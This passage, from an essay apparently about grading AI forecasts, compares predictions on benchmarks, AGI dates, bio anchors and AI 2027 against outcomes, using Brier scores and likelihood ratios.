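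Other forecasters did not make the same mistake. AI Digest's respondents gave a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, which was right. Todd expected only 32% a year later and was still above most of the panel. AI Digest's respondents expected SWE-bench Verified scores and public concern to rise faster than they did. "Almost everyone" in Todd's sample expected progress to be slower than it was, but people who already expected rapid progress did reasonably well on benchmarks.

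A different choice of forecasts reverses the result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions. By mid-August it had settled five of the 12, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The four incorrect predictions were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, become smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and join the workforce as agents that year. Loud predictions are usually extreme, so this selection makes forecasters seem to expect progress too soon.

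A prediction that comes true a year late counts as a miss in the ledger, but Todd treats it as only slightly optimistic. The deadline can greatly affect a forecast's score. *2025 in AI predictions* includes Aidan McLau's 60% forecast that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. None did, so his Brier score is 0.36. If OpenAI's proof from nine months later holds up, Todd's 7% forecast, with a deadline two years after McLau's, will score 0.86.

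Todd's finding about company leaders needs the most caution, because their boldest claims have not yet been resolved. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei as predicting systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Even if Todd's rule of thumb is right for short forecasts, it leaves a wide range for long ones. In March 2025, early 2027 was about 22 months away, and multiplying that by one to three gives a range from early 2027 to autumn 2030.

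### The dates that kept receding

More than a third of the 95 older predictions that Armstrong and Sotala analysed put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Forecasters kept giving similar intervals as time passed, so the predicted date moved back by about a year each year. A 20-year forecast is comfortable for the forecaster because it is soon enough to interest people but distant enough that few will remember to check it.

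This history is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of a date, but it can't show that the current ones are wrong. Until AGI arrives, every prediction of its date has either failed or not yet come due, so all the predictions that have come due would be failures even if a current one is right.

Forecasters have done much better on specific milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored 12 predictions from the 2016 AI Impacts survey and found that the experts' median dates were too early for six and too late for six. The only outcome outside the experts' 90% intervals was that AI had not yet mastered the video game Angry Birds. Good calibration would produce about one such miss in 12. Yet between the 2022 and 2023 surveys in the same series, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier.

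Kokotajlo also made forecasts before *AI 2027*, in a 2021 blog post describing the next five years of AI. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander considers most of that post correct but lists some errors. For example, American limits on chip exports to China and AI that beat people at the board game Diplomacy both came earlier than Kokotajlo expected, and the rise in AI propaganda he predicted didn't happen. Alexander's praise is not independent, because he also rewrote drafts of *AI 2027*.

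### From benchmarks to the date of AGI

A forecast can use the right metrics and still get the date wrong. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" compared the growth of computing power with estimates, based partly on the human brain, of how much AGI would need. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the report with foreseeing that larger training runs would drive progress, but says its predicted date, in the 2050s, was about 20 years too late.

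The largest error was in the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, but the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow 3.7-fold at the first rate and 243-fold at the second. The verdict of "20 years too late" is a forecast, though, because AGI hasn't arrived by the definitions most forecasters use.

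The AI Digest survey is a more direct test. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the rest, but Epoch AI found that the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. A year of benchmark results therefore gave almost no reason to prefer one group's timeline over the other's.

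Forecasters can also expect the same benchmark results but disagree about what those results mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree mainly about how closely benchmarks track progress towards AGI. If two forecasters give the same probability to a benchmark result, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result can't favour either of them.

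In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania similarly distinguishes between predicting that AI will improve quickly and predicting that it will transform the world. He thinks people in the industry have clearly been right about the first, which makes the lack of disruption more puzzling. Revenue is a partial exception, because it measures use by paying customers and grew faster than even optimistic forecasters expected. But customers also pay for tools that help people without replacing them.

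Questions about how much AI speeds up research are closer to the disagreement. Kokotajlo's version of the model gave a chance of less than 4% to a speed-up like the one the AI Futures Project infers from METR's study. If that inference is right, the forecast earns a Brier score of at least 0.92, which is terrible. But if the model gave 4% and a forecaster who expected later dates gave 1%, the result would still favour the model by 4 to 1.
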